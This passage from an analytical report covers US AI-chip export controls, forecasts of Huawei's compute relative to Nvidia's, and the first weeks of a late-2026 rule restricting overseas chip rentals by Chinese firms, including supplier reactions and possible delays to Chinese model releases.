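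Epoch AI expects the gap to remain wide in 2028. It forecasts that Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two factors puts Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

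Over a longer period, the effect of the controls depends on enforcement. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and later if the United States extends and enforces its controls on equipment. This forecast is a judgement, and the industry has surprised forecasters before. Epoch AI, for example, had to double its figure for Huawei's 2025 output.

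Many of the most prominent claims about export controls come from companies with a stake in them. Anthropic, which argues for tighter controls, competes with Chinese developers, and Nvidia earns money from exports. A Huawei executive has said that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the US restrictions. Xu's admission that Huawei can't meet demand is more informative because it runs against his company's interest.

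### The first weeks of the rental rule

By 5 December 2026, the new rule had been in force for 16 days. Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they couldn't deliver existing orders. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused related loans. Oracle had already cancelled a planned lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials raised concerns.

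Two Chinese developers may also release models later than planned. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November release. One source said the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the time between its major models could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all access to chips abroad.

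The rule almost certainly did not cause the original delay of GLM-5.5. A developer planning a November release has normally finished most of the training before that month, and the rule took effect only on the 19th. In September, US companies had also begun to disrupt distillation by Chinese developers, which could slow the later stages of training. The Moonshot statement describes what might happen after a complete loss of access, but existing providers may still obtain licences.

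Those providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS will accept comments on the rule until 19 January. Chinese companies may meanwhile move some work to data centres in the United States, where renting remains legal for them. Sales and import data for the first full quarter under the rule will not exist until well into 2027. Satellite images may show sooner whether builders in Johor have stopped work, but they can't show who is using the chips already there.
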